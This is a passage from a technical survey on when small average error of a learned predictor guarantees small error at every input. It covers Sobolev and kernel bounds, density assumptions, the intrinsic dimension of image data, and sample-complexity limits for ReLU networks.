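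*Endpoint Sobolev Embedding* (2024) explains where the double logarithm comes from, using a stack of bumps in which each is half as wide as the one before and the k-th has height 1/k. In two dimensions, halving a bump's width leaves its integrated squared slope unchanged, because the squared slope quadruples while the area falls to a quarter. The slopes of different bumps occur in separate rings, so their contributions add up to a multiple of the sum of 1/k², which is finite, while the heights add up to the sum of 1/k, which diverges.

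The function u grows so slowly that it is only about 5.4 at a distance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from the origin. Analysts therefore often use a slightly weaker result at the threshold. In two dimensions, the Brezis–Gallouët inequality bounds the sup norm by the order-1 norm times the square root of a logarithm that contains a norm of order above 1. *Global well-posedness of quadratic and subquadratic half wave Schrödinger equations* (2023) includes a version of this inequality. Further below the threshold, spikes are less mild, as with the narrow cones in ten dimensions.

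### Images and ReLU networks

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. For inputs of this dimension, the embedding theorem requires more than 1,536 derivatives. With 1,537, the exponent 1 − d/(2s) is 1/1,537, so halving the guaranteed pointwise error requires dividing ε by 2¹⁵³⁷, or about 10⁴⁶³. Raising the exponent to 1/2 requires 3,072 derivatives.

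Many networks don't have even two derivatives with a finite mean square. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. *Phase Transitions, Distance Functions, and Implicit Neural Representations* (2021) describes how composing these units produces a continuous function made of linear pieces, with a constant gradient on each piece. The gradient is bounded, so the Lipschitz argument applies. But the gradient jumps where two pieces meet, so the second derivative isn't a function with a finite mean square.

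Sobolev norms also exist for fractional s, through the weight (1 + |ξ|²)^s, so they can measure exactly how smooth a kink is. IMPA's lecture slides *Sobolev Spaces* compute the frequency amplitudes of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 and back. These fall like 1/|ξ|, so the norm is finite only for s below 1/2. A kink is the integral of a jump, which adds one order, so its norm is finite only for s below 3/2. The limit is the same in any number of dimensions, because the kink lies along a surface and only the direction through the surface matters. It is above d/2 in one and two dimensions, but not in three or more. The error function e = f − f* has the same kinks as the network f, unless the target has matching kinks in the same places.

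Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), gives a network with derivatives of every order, but these derivatives can be enormous. The 1,538th derivative of softplus at zero has size 2 × 1,537!/π¹⁵³⁸, or about 10³⁴⁶⁸. The constant C also becomes very small in high dimensions, so this number alone doesn't show how weak the bound is. It does show that a network can be infinitely differentiable and still have a Sobolev norm too large to be useful in practice.

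If images lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, the surface's dimension replaces 3,072. Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, note that Sobolev functions on compact surfaces have embedding properties similar to those in flat space. A 30-dimensional surface would require 16 derivatives instead of 1,537, which is still more than a ReLU network has.

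### Using errors at test points

Researchers who reconstruct functions from scattered measurements use a version of these inequalities, called a sampling inequality, with the errors at a finite set of points in place of ε. Its key quantity is the fill distance h, the farthest that any input in the domain lies from its nearest test point. *Error analysis for a statistical finite element method* (2022) quotes a result that, for the sup norm, reads

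η ≤ C (h^(s − d/2) S + √(sum of squared errors at the test points)),

provided s > d/2 and h is small enough. Even if the predictor is exactly right at every test point, the first term remains. It covers what the error could do in the gaps.

Krieg and Sonnleitner (2020), in *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions*, proved that when the Sobolev norm uses mean squares and error is measured in the sup norm, the size of the largest gap (the fill distance) determines how good a set of points is. For weaker measures of error, an average over the gaps is enough to determine this, and random points do as well as the best possible ones.

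### Kernel spaces

Smoothness is one way to prevent spikes. Another is to choose a class of functions in which they can't occur, or can occur only at a known price. In a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the value of a function at x is its inner product with a fixed function K(·, x), where K is the kernel:

e(x) = ⟨e, K(·, x)⟩.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, |e(x)| ≤ √K(x, x) × ‖e‖_H, where ‖e‖_H is the norm of e in the space H. For the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x) = 1, so an error of 1 at any input requires a norm of at least 1, however narrow the spike is.

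A small ε doesn't make ‖e‖_H small, so one more step is needed to use the average error. Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling recovery in L_2 and other norms*, write the kernel as a sum of σ_k² b_k(x) b_k(y). The functions b_k are orthonormal under the input distribution, meaning that the mean of b_j b_k is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise, and the numbers σ_k decrease. A special case of their argument gives, for every m,

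η ≤ Λ_m ε + T_m ‖e‖_H.

Λ_m is the largest possible ratio of sup norm to L2 norm among linear combinations of b₁, …, b_m. T_m² is the largest value over all x of the tail sum Σ_{k>m} σ_k² b_k(x)². The argument is the same as in the frequency proof, with m in place of the radius R.

Suppose σ_k = 1/k and every b_k has absolute value at most 1. Then Λ_m ≤ √m and T_m ≤ 1/√m. Choosing m near ‖e‖_H/ε gives η ≤ 2√(ε‖e‖_H), which is 0.02 when ε = 0.0001 and ‖e‖_H = 1. For a Sobolev space of order s in d dimensions, σ_k falls roughly like k^(−s/d), and the sum of the σ_k² is finite exactly when s > d/2. So the Sobolev spaces that satisfy the embedding condition are also kernel spaces.

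Kernel methods have an advantage here because many of them penalise ‖f‖_H during training, and the developer can compute it afterwards. But, as with the Lipschitz constant, the error's norm also depends on the target, and ‖e‖_H may be as large as ‖f‖_H + ‖f*‖_H. If the target isn't in the space, its norm is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

### Polynomials and the Christoffel function

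If the error is a combination of only n fixed functions, the tail term disappears and η is at most Λ_n ε. The bound on the pointwise error is then proportional to the average error, rather than to a lower power of it. Polynomials in one variable are the classic example, and we can calculate Λ_n exactly for them.

Let inputs be uniform on [−1, 1] and let e be a polynomial with n coefficients, so its degree is at most n − 1. The Legendre polynomials P₀, P₁, P₂, … have degrees 0, 1, 2, … and are orthogonal to each other. They satisfy |P_k(x)| ≤ 1 on the interval, with P_k(1) = 1, and the mean of P_k² is 1/(2k + 1). The functions b_k = √(2k + 1) P_k are therefore orthonormal. Write e as the sum of c_k b_k for k from 0 to n − 1. The mean square of e is the sum of the c_k², and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

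e(x)² ≤ (sum of c_k²) × (sum of b_k(x)²) = ε² × (sum of (2k + 1) P_k(x)²).

The last sum is at most 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n². So

η² ≤ n² ε², or η ≤ nε.

Equality occurs at x = 1 when c_k = √(2k + 1). For n = 2, this gives the line 1 + 3x, which has a root mean square of 2 and equals 4 at x = 1. Approximation theorists call the sum of the b_k(x)² the Christoffel function, though some texts use that name for its reciprocal. Krieg and colleagues get n²/2 instead of n² because they use ordinary length on [−1, 1], which totals 2, rather than a probability distribution.

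The sum also shows where the error can be large. For a polynomial of degree 10, it is 121 at the ends of the interval but only about 7.3 in the middle, so the error is at most 11ε at the ends and about 2.7ε at zero. A different input distribution changes the b_k and hence the sum, but the maximum of the sum is always at least n, because each b_k² has mean 1 and the sum therefore has mean n. Λ_n is therefore at least √n, so larger classes have weaker guarantees.

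In high dimensions this approach can give a far tighter bound than the cone bound. If the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]^d and e is linear, the sum is at most 1 + 3d, so for d = 3,072 the largest error is at most about 96 times the average error. For quadratic e and the same d, the factor is about 6,500. But if e is a polynomial that can have degree up to m in each coordinate separately, the factor is (m + 1)^d, which is 1,024 for m = 1 and d = 10.

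The target f* need not be exactly a polynomial. If f is a polynomial with n coefficients and some polynomial p of the same kind is within δ of f* everywhere, then f differs from p by at most ε + δ on average, and η is at most n(ε + δ) + δ.

### Why networks have no such constant

The polynomial argument depends on the b_k being fixed in advance, with only their coefficients free. Training a neural network also changes the functions that it combines. Consider

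(2/w) × [ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − w/2) + ReLU(x − w)].

A network with three hidden units can produce a triangular spike of width w. The ratio of the spike's largest value to its root mean square is √(3/w), which grows without limit as w shrinks. For a polynomial with three coefficients, this ratio is never above 3.

The spike needs a large weight, 2/w, so a cap on the weights would rule out the narrowest spikes. This effectively limits the network's slope, which leads back to the Lipschitz bound. If the hidden units are fixed instead and only the final layer is trained, the network is a combination of n fixed functions and has a finite Λ_n, but the target must also be close to such a combination.

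Berner and colleagues draw the same contrast for learning from samples, where m exact values determine a polynomial of degree less than m, but small ReLU networks can have features that no feasible number of samples would reveal.

Mathematicians have extended the Christoffel function to nonlinear classes by defining it at each x as the largest ratio of |e(x)| to the L2 norm of e, over all e in the class. The definition in *Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation* (2024) covers neural networks but allows the value to be infinite, as it is for the three-unit network. *Convergence bounds for local least squares approximation* (2022) considers a related quantity, the variation constant, for tensor networks, which multiply simple functions of the separate coordinates. The paper describes these as a subclass of neural networks. Over the full class, the constant suffers from the curse of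 dimensionality, although such models often work well in practice. The paper therefore studies only functions in a small neighbourhood of the best approximation, where it can bound the constant tightly from above and below. Such a guarantee applies only once training has brought the predictor into that neighbourhood.

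## The lower bound on input density

The cone formula and its versions for higher derivatives depend on p_min, and they give no bound on the error if the input density can fall to zero. The half-height argument does not require a positive p_min, because it uses only the probability mass in a ball around the input in question. That mass can be large enough even where P has no density.

### The strong density assumption

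Statisticians combine the density lower bound with a shape condition that excludes cusps. The result is the strong density assumption, which Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, define as follows. P puts all its probability on a closed, bounded set A, the support. There are positive constants c₀ and r₀ such that, for every x in A and every radius r up to r₀,

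volume of the part of the ball inside A ≥ c₀ v_d r^d.

The density also lies between two positive constants, p_min and p_max, everywhere on A. The earlier argument about corners shows that the unit cube meets the shape condition with c₀ = 2^(−d) and r₀ = 1/2.

Audibert and Tsybakov illustrate the shape condition with the set of points where |x₁|^q + … + |x_d|^q ≤ 1. For q ≥ 1 this set is convex and meets the condition. For q < 1 it is a star with cusps, and no c₀ and r₀ satisfy the condition. When q = 1/2 in the plane, the star is about s²/2 wide at a small distance s from the tip at (1, 0), so its area within distance r of the tip is about r³/6. At r = 0.1 that is 0.5% of the area of the disc of radius r around the tip, and the share keeps shrinking as r decreases.

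Under the strong density assumption, the ball mass is at least c₀ p_min v_d r^d, so the half-height formula holds at every point of A with c₀ p_min in place of p_min, as long as η/(2L) is at most r₀. At the tip of the star, the ball mass shrinks like r³ instead of r², so the upper bound on η is proportional to ε^(2/5) instead of ε^(1/2).

Regions of low density can also make it harder to achieve a small average error. Audibert and Tsybakov compare the best possible learning rates for yes-or-no classification with and without a positive p_min. Suppose that inputs have two coordinates, that the probability of yes is a Lipschitz function of the input, and that the share of inputs where this probability is within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t². With n training examples, the rate of avoidable mistakes falls like n^(−3/4) under the strong density assumption but only like n^(−1/2) without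 it. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01. *On Rate-Optimal Partitioning Classification* (2023) explains that, for classifiers that divide the input space into cells and take a vote in each, the strong density assumption keeps the probability of every cell away from zero.

### The doubling condition

Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, use a weaker condition that concerns ball mass directly. A distribution P on [0,1] is doubling, with constant D, if

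P([x − 2r, x + 2r]) ≤ D × P([x − r, x + r])

for every x in [0,1] and every r > 0. The uniform distribution has D = 2, and a density between p_min and p_max has D of at most 4p_max/p_min. Densities proportional to x^α also qualify, although they vanish at zero when α is positive. Some doubling distributions have no density.

The condition rules out gaps (intervals of probability zero inside [0,1]) and densities that vanish too abruptly. In one of Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov's examples, the interval [0, r] has probability exp(1 − 1/r). Doubling r from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies this probability by about 22,000, and this factor grows without limit as r shrinks.

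Doubling limits how fast the ball mass can shrink. The interval [x − 1, x + 1] contains all of [0,1] and so has probability 1. Each halving of the radius divides the probability by at most D, which gives, for any r up to 1,

P([x − r, x + r]) ≥ r^(log₂ D) / D.

Using this in the half-height argument makes η at most proportional to ε^(2/(2 + log₂ D)), so log₂ D replaces the dimension. For D = 2 the exponent is 2/3, as before. If the density is positive but very uneven, D can be in the hundreds, and p_min gives the better bound.

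### A bound that varies from point to point

The half-height inequality, which holds for any P, can be rearranged as

η(x)² × P(ball of radius η(x)/(2L) around x) ≤ 4ε²,

where η(x) = |e(x)|. The left side grows with η(x), so for each x there is a largest value that satisfies the inequality. It is small where inputs are common and large where they are rare. Anyone with a large supply of inputs can estimate the ball mass by counting, without knowing the right answers for them.

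Suppose inputs lie in [0,1] and the middle half, from 0.25 to 0.75, has a density a thousand times lower than the two outer quarters. The densities are then about 0.002 and 2, and roughly one input in a thousand lands in the middle half. Where the density is constant around x, the cone formula gives a slightly sharper bound than the half-height argument:

η(x)³ ≤ 1.5 Lε² / p(x).

For L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the error is at most 0.009 well inside the outer quarters and at most 0.09 near the centre. Using p_min for the whole interval would give the weaker limit of 0.09 throughout.

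In d dimensions, the limit on η is proportional to p(x)^(−1/(d+2)). A thousandfold drop in density therefore raises the limit by a factor of 10 in one dimension, but only by a factor of about 1.8 in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, a slightly taller cone has a much larger volume, which makes up for the lower density.

### Least squares with uneven data

The inequality above takes ε as given. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov instead derive the error at each input from the training data, for one particular method. They assume n examples with inputs in [0,1] and standard normal noise in the outputs. The predictor f minimizes the sum of squared errors on the examples among all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The target f* must have Lipschitz constant at most 1 − δ for some positive δ.

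For each x, let t_n(x) be the solution t of

t² P([x − t, x + t]) = (log n)/n.

Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov prove that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, |f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ K t_n(x) at every x at once. The constant K depends only on δ and the doubling constant D. Where the density changes gradually and is not too small, t_n(x) is roughly

((log n) / (n p(x)))^(1/3),

so n p(x) acts as the number of examples available near x. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For any method there is a 1-Lipschitz target for which, with at least some fixed probability, the error somewhere is t_n(x)/12 or more.

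The equation for t_n(x) has the same form as the point-by-point bound, with (log n)/n in place of 4ε², and gives a much stronger result than the average error alone implies. The mean squared error of least squares falls like n^(−2/3), so the point-by-point bound gives a pointwise error of order n^(−2/9). For n = 1,000,000 that is about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for n^(−1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. The general bound is weaker because it also covers predictors whose whole error sits in a single cone. Least squares spreads its error over roughly n^(1/3) neighbourhoods, each of which contributes only about 1/n to the mean square.

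The proof is by contradiction. Suppose f misses the target f* by more than K t_n(x) at some x. Let g be a function that equals f outside a short interval around x and lies between f and f* at every data point. Because f has the smallest squared error, the sum of (f − g)² over the data is at most twice the sum of the noise times (f − g). But f − g is large near x, and about (log n)/t_n(x)² data points lie within t_n(x) of it, so the sum of squares is at least about (K²/4) log n. The noise term is at most a multiple of K^(2/3) log n, which is smaller once K is large, so the two bounds contradict each other. Constructing g is the hard part, because f typically has the steepest allowed slope on small stretches, which leaves little room to alter it.

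In the example with the rare middle half, a million training examples give t_n(x) of about 0.015 in the outer quarters and 0.15 near the centre, where only about a thousand of the examples fall. These figures show how the error scales, but they are not usable limits, because the proof's K grows quickly with the doubling constant D, and the abrupt drop in density makes D about 1,000. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov did not try to make K small.

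A gradual drop in density avoids the problem, because the theorem requires doubling only for radii below a limit that shrinks as n grows. In one example, the density slopes down from both ends to a minimum of n^(−1/4) log n on the middle half. The ordinary doubling constant grows without bound as n increases, but a constant of 8 is enough for the restricted condition once n is large. The error falls like n^(−1/4) in the middle, compared with roughly n^(−1/3) near the ends.

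If the density vanishes at a point x₀ in proportion to |x − x₀|^α, the error there is of order

((log n)/n)^(1/(α+3)).

For the density (α + 1)x^α and a million examples, t_n(0) is 0.024 for α = 0, 0.061 for α = 1, 0.11 for α = 2 and 0.25 for α = 5. The slow rate applies only within about t_n(0) of zero. Farther away, the error is of order ((log n)/(n x^α))^(1/3).

Such low-density regions matter most when the predictor is later used on a different mix of inputs. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov mention a predictor of drug responses trained on one hospital's patients and used at another. Suppose the training density is (α + 1)x^α but the inputs in use are uniform. The mean squared error in use still falls like n^(−2/3), up to logarithms, if α is below 3/2. Above 3/2 it falls like n^(−3/(3+α)), because the region near zero contributes most of the error. Extra examples from the new distribution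 can improve the rate. For α = 3 and a million original examples, this takes well over about 3,700 extra examples, ignoring constants.

These results also cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer of at least n − 1 units, provided training finds the best fit among all such networks that obey the Lipschitz limit. For inputs with d > 1 coordinates, Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov conjecture the corresponding equation, but do not prove it, for functions whose smoothness exceeds d/2. Lipschitz functions have smoothness 1, so they meet this condition only when d = 1.

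### Inputs outside the support

Changing f outside the support of the input density doesn't change ε, so the average error doesn't measure the error there. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov note that no method can learn the target on [0, 1/2] if the density is zero there, however many training examples it has.

A Lipschitz constant still gives some control close to the support:

|e(x)| ≤ (largest error on the support) + L × (distance from x to the support).

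With L = 1, the error can be 0.5 at a point 0.5 away from the support, even if the predictor is perfect on the support. It is also hard to tell from data where the support ends, because a sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none from a region whose probability is one in a million.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Most combinations of pixel values look like random noise, so natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Many researchers assume that these images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions (the manifold hypothesis). If P puts all its probability on such a surface, the strong density assumption fails, because the surface has zero volume and P has no density in the full space.

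When the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension m, a small ball of radius r around a point still has a well-defined mass of about p v_m r^m, where p is now the density per unit of m-dimensional area. The exponent in the Lipschitz bound is therefore 2/(m+2), as in the theorem by Finlay and colleagues.

A guarantee for the whole surface needs a lower limit on the area of such balls at every point. The Bishop–Gromov theorem, which Tan and colleagues use to count how many separate balls fit on a surface, supplies one for closed surfaces without an edge. Let V(r) be the volume of a ball of radius r in a reference space of constant curvature, chosen so that the surface is nowhere more negatively curved (in the sense of Ricci curvature). The theorem says that the ratio of a ball's volume on the surface to V(r) never rises as r grows. A ball whose radius is the surface's full diameter contains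 everything, so every smaller ball has a volume of at least

(total volume of the surface) × V(r) / V(diameter).

If the density on the surface is bounded below as well, this gives a lower limit on ball mass at every point.

The better exponent applies only on the surface. Suppose the error e(x) is L times the distance from x to the surface. This function has Lipschitz constant L and is zero on the surface, so its average error is zero, but it grows steadily as x moves away. Adding or subtracting 0.01 at each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by a distance of 0.55. With L = 1, this faint change could produce an error of 0.55 if it pointed straight off the surface. Moves off the surface are one proposed explanation of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error).

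### Measured dimensions of images

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated m for several standard image collections in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. On an m-dimensional surface, the number of data points within distance r of an image grows like r^m, so the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours can be used to estimate m. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each. The ranges reflect different choices of how many neighbours to use. As a check, they applied the method to images that a generator had produced from ten adjustable numbers, and the estimates were close to ten.

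The nearest-neighbour method does much worse when the true dimension is high. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, built two artificial image collections with 100 dimensions each, and the method gave estimates of 34 to 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Near the surface, the model's corrections point almost straight back towards it. The researchers add many small random disturbances to one image, count the independent directions that the corrections span, and subtract that count from the number of pixels to get the dimension m. Their estimates for the two collections were 98 and 100.

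On MNIST, the diffusion method gave estimates ranging from 66 dimensions for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, while nearest neighbours gave about 14. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained networks to compress the digits into a limited number of values and reconstruct them. The reconstructions were still improving rapidly at 14 values and levelled off near the diffusion estimate. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes the nearest-neighbour figures as severe underestimates.

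The table gives the Lipschitz bound for these estimates. The last column is 2^(m+2), the factor by which the mean squared error must shrink to halve the guaranteed pointwise error.

| Images | Method | Estimated m | Exponent 2/(m+2) | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours | 7–13 | 0.22–0.13 | 512 to 33,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours | 13–26 | 0.13–0.07 | 33,000 to 3 × 10⁸ |
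| ImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 26–43 | 0.07–0.04 | 3 × 10⁸ to 4 × 10¹³ |
| MNIST | Diffusion model | 66–152 | 0.03–0.01 | 3 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10⁴⁶ |

For CIFAR-10, this is far smaller than the factor of about 10⁹²⁵ for all 3,072 coordinates. At the upper estimate it is still far too large to be practical, and the true dimension is probably higher. The diffusion estimates for MNIST, the simplest of the three collections, make the Lipschitz bound useless in practice.

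A single value of m may not fit every image in a collection. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) allows for several separate surfaces and assigns each image the dimension of the surface that contains it, so the exponent in the error bound varies between images. The theory behind such local estimates is still developing. The first correctness proof for FLIPD, a leading diffusion-based estimator, covered only flat surfaces. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) call this assumption highly unrealistic in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*.

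In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) question the idea of a fixed surface. They trained a network to estimate the density of 64 × 64-pixel greyscale ImageNet images, and the estimates for test images differed by a factor of up to about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. A bound based on p_min would use the lowest density for every image, which in 4,096 dimensions would raise the limit on η for the most probable images by a factor of about 2,600.

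Guth and colleagues found that the probability in the neighbourhood of an image varies far less than the density, and is of the same order for high-density and low-density images. Images of small objects on plain backgrounds have a high density, but their neighbourhoods have few dimensions. Densely textured images have a low density, but their neighbourhoods have nearly all 4,096 dimensions and so hold much more volume. The dimension also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. These results come from a learned density with no guarantee of accuracy, although two networks trained on separate halves of the data gave nearly the same values. Guth and colleagues consider the dimensions too high to explain how networks learn from so few images.

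### Finite domains

If P gives positive probability to a single input x, that input alone contributes P({x}) × e(x)² to the mean square. Hence

|e(x)| ≤ ε / √P({x}).

This bound requires no assumptions about smoothness, distance or dimension, so f and f* can both jump arbitrarily between inputs. It is also the best possible bound, because all of the error may occur at x. If a machine has 10,000 equally likely settings and ε is 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 at every setting. If ε is 0.01, the error is below 0.5 at every input whose probability exceeds 0.0004.

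All digital inputs form finite domains, but most of these domains are far too large for this bound to be useful. Guth and colleagues estimate that about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible greyscale images with 64 × 64 pixels and 256 brightness levels are natural images. For an image with probability 10⁻⁵¹⁸⁰, the limit on the error is 10²⁵⁹⁰ε. Most long questions in natural language are also individually very rare. A useful bound for such inputs has to pool the probability of many neighbouring inputs, which again requires a limit on how much the error can change between neighbours.

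## Whether learning from samples can reach small error everywhere

The bounds so far limit the pointwise error when the average error is known. A developer starts instead with a finite set of examples, and can ask how many are needed to make the error small at every input. Two results on this question seem to conflict. For smooth targets, accuracy at every input takes barely more examples than accuracy on average. When the target is itself a ReLU network, a manageable number of examples is enough for accuracy on average, but accuracy at every input takes infeasibly many.

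### Smooth targets

In 1980 and 1982 the statistician Charles Stone worked out the best possible learning rates for smooth targets, which Imaizumi uses as a benchmark. The inputs fill the cube [0,1]^d with a density above some positive p_min, the outputs contain noise, and the target has smoothness β, meaning roughly that its derivatives up to order β stay below a fixed limit. A Lipschitz target has β = 1. With n examples, the best achievable average error falls like

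n^(−β/(2β+d)),

and the best achievable sup norm of the error falls like

((log n)/n)^(β/(2β+d)).

A simple method shows where both formulas come from when β = 1. It divides the cube into cells of side h and predicts the mean of the example outputs in each cell. The target varies by about h within a cell. Each cell holds about n h^d examples, so noise shifts the mean by about 1/√(n h^d). These two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2+d)), which gives the first rate. The sup norm depends on the worst of the 1/h^d cells, where the noise is larger than usual by a factor of about √(log n). Balancing h against this larger noise gives the second rate.

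With a million examples of a Lipschitz target in ten dimensions, the average error is about 0.32 and the largest error about 0.39, ignoring constants. The two are close only because the average error already falls so slowly as examples are added. In d dimensions, halving either error takes about 2^(d+2) times as many examples.

### Targets that are ReLU networks

Berner and colleagues consider targets that are ReLU networks with N layers, up to 3d units per layer and no weight larger than c in absolute value. Their conditions favour the learner. It receives exact values without noise, can choose each sample point after seeing the earlier values, can use randomness, and has unlimited computing time. To guarantee an error of at most η at every input, for every such target, it still needs at least

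m ≥ [ c^N (3d)^(N−2) / (512η) ]^d

samples. For d = 15, c = 2, N = 7 and η = 1/1024, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, roughly the square of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet a network of this size has only about 11,000 weights.

Small average error requires far fewer samples. The number depends on the pseudodimension of the class of targets, which measures how many points the class can fit in arbitrary patterns. For ReLU networks, the pseudodimension is at most proportional to the number of weights times the number of layers, up to logarithmic factors. If the outputs stay within a fixed range, reaching a mean squared error of δ takes at most on the order of (pseudodimension)/δ² samples, which grows only polynomially with d. However, finding the network that best fits those samples may take an infeasible amount of computing time.

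The lower bound for uniform accuracy comes from a network that is zero everywhere except on one small bump. For a single coordinate t and a centre y, two ReLU units can produce

Λ(t) = M × [ReLU(t − y + 1/M) − 2 ReLU(t − y)].

This function is zero up to y − 1/M, rises to 1 at y, then falls and keeps falling below zero. The network adds one such function for each coordinate, subtracts d − 1 and applies another ReLU:

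ReLU( Λ₁(x₁) + … + Λ_d(x_d) − (d − 1) ).

Each Λ is at most 1, so the sum can exceed d − 1 only if all d terms are positive, which requires every coordinate to lie within 1/M of the centre. The result is a bump of height 1 inside a cube of side 2/M.

The limit on the weights prevents the network from building a narrow bump of height 1 in its first two layers, but later layers can amplify a lower bump. Each unit adds up 3d copies of the bump, each weighted by c, so every extra layer multiplies the height by 3dc. Berner and colleagues show that the final height is at least λ/(Md), where λ = c^N (3d)^(N−1)/12.

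Suppose the learner takes m samples. Let k be m^(1/d), rounded up, and set M = 8k. The domain then has room for (4k)^d separate bumps, which is at least 4^d times m. Each sample lies inside at most one bump, so most bumps contain no samples. If the target is one of these empty bumps or its negative, every sampled value is zero, so the learner must return the same predictor for both. For one of the two targets, that predictor is wrong by at least the bump's height. The height is proportional to 1/M, so the guaranteed error falls only like m^(−1/d).

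Choosing the points adaptively doesn't help, because the values seen so far are all zero and don't indicate where to sample next. Choosing them at random doesn't help either, since any set of points misses most of the possible bumps. Measuring the target's slope at each sample doesn't help, because the slope is also zero outside the bump.

The same bump hardly affects the average error. It occupies a share of the cube proportional to 1/m, so its L2 norm falls like m^(−1/2 − 1/d), which is faster than m^(−1/2) in every dimension.

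The number 10¹⁶⁰ depends heavily on the weight limit. In the example, limiting every weight to 1/√45, or about 0.15, lowers the bound to about 5 × 10⁴¹. With a limit of 1/45, the bound is less than one sample, so it places no restriction on the number of samples. Berner and colleagues note that tighter weight limits reduce the required number of samples, but it can still grow exponentially with d once η is small enough.

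### The matching upper bound

Berner and colleagues also prove that a simple method comes fairly close to the lower bound. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the Lipschitz constants of its layers. For weights up to c, this product is at most

L = √d × c^N (3d)^(N−1).

The learner divides the cube into K^d equal cells, samples the target at the centre of each, and uses that value throughout the cell. No input is farther than √d/(2K) from its cell's centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2K). With m samples, this bound is at most L√d × m^(−1/d).

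The upper and lower bounds agree on how the error depends on the number of samples, the weight limit and the number of layers. They differ by a factor that depends on d, and raising this factor to the power d widens the gap in the number of samples. In the example, the upper bound is about 10²⁴³ samples and the lower bound is about 10¹⁶⁰. Berner and colleagues suspect that neither bound is optimal, but even 10¹⁶⁰ samples would be impossible to collect.

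### Teacher and student networks

These bounds concern the worst target in the class. To test ordinary training on less extreme targets, Berner and colleagues trained "student" networks to copy randomly generated "teacher" networks. The teachers had five layers of width 32, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. For each combination of input dimension (one or three) and number of samples (100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000), they used 40 teachers and trained students with three widths, three batch sizes and three random seeds, for a total of 8,640 training runs. They measured each student's error at about 17 million random inputs and, for each number of samples, reported the result of the best training set-up on its hardest teacher.

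The largest errors were clearly above the L1 and L2 averages in both dimensions. In one dimension, the largest error also seemed to stop falling as the number of samples grew. The earlier example comes from this experiment, where a student missed narrow spikes in its teacher that were much like the bumps in the proof.

Random teachers are much less steep than the worst networks in their class. With one input and these weight limits, the construction in the proof gives a bump with a slope of at least 2,700, because the effects of all the weights add up. In a random network, positive and negative weights mostly cancel. Berner and colleagues leave open whether large pointwise errors are typical or occur only for rare targets. Their theorem also covers only ReLU networks, and they expect other activation functions to require substantially new methods.

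### Why the two results agree

In both settings, the learner can miss a bump between its samples. If the target has Lipschitz constant L, a bump that avoids m samples can have a height of about L × m^(−1/d), apart from factors that depend on d. Stone's rates treat L as a constant, but L can be very large for deep networks. In the 15-dimensional example, the bumps have slopes of at least 2 × 10¹⁰. The required number of samples is proportional to L^d, so slopes this steep contribute a factor of at least 10¹⁵⁴ to the 10¹⁶⁰.

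The average error behaves differently in the two settings because the targets can have different numbers of bumps. A Lipschitz function can have a bump in every gap between the samples at once, and its average error is then a fixed fraction of its largest error. A network with 11,000 weights can have only relatively few bumps, and these barely change the average. Restricting the targets to small networks therefore greatly reduces the number of samples needed for average accuracy, but has little effect on the number needed for uniform accuracy.

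The table shows how many times more samples it takes to halve each error, ignoring logarithmic factors. The figures for smooth targets allow for noise, while those for the largest error on network targets assume exact values.

| Dimension d | Smooth targets, β = 1, either error | Smooth targets, β = 2, either error | Network targets, largest error | Network targets, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
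| 1 | 8 | 5.7 | 2 | at most 16 |
| 3 | 32 | 11 | 8 | at most 16 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 | 1,024 | at most 16 |
| 15 | 131,072 | 724 | 32,768 | at most 16 |

### ReLU networks fitted to smooth targets

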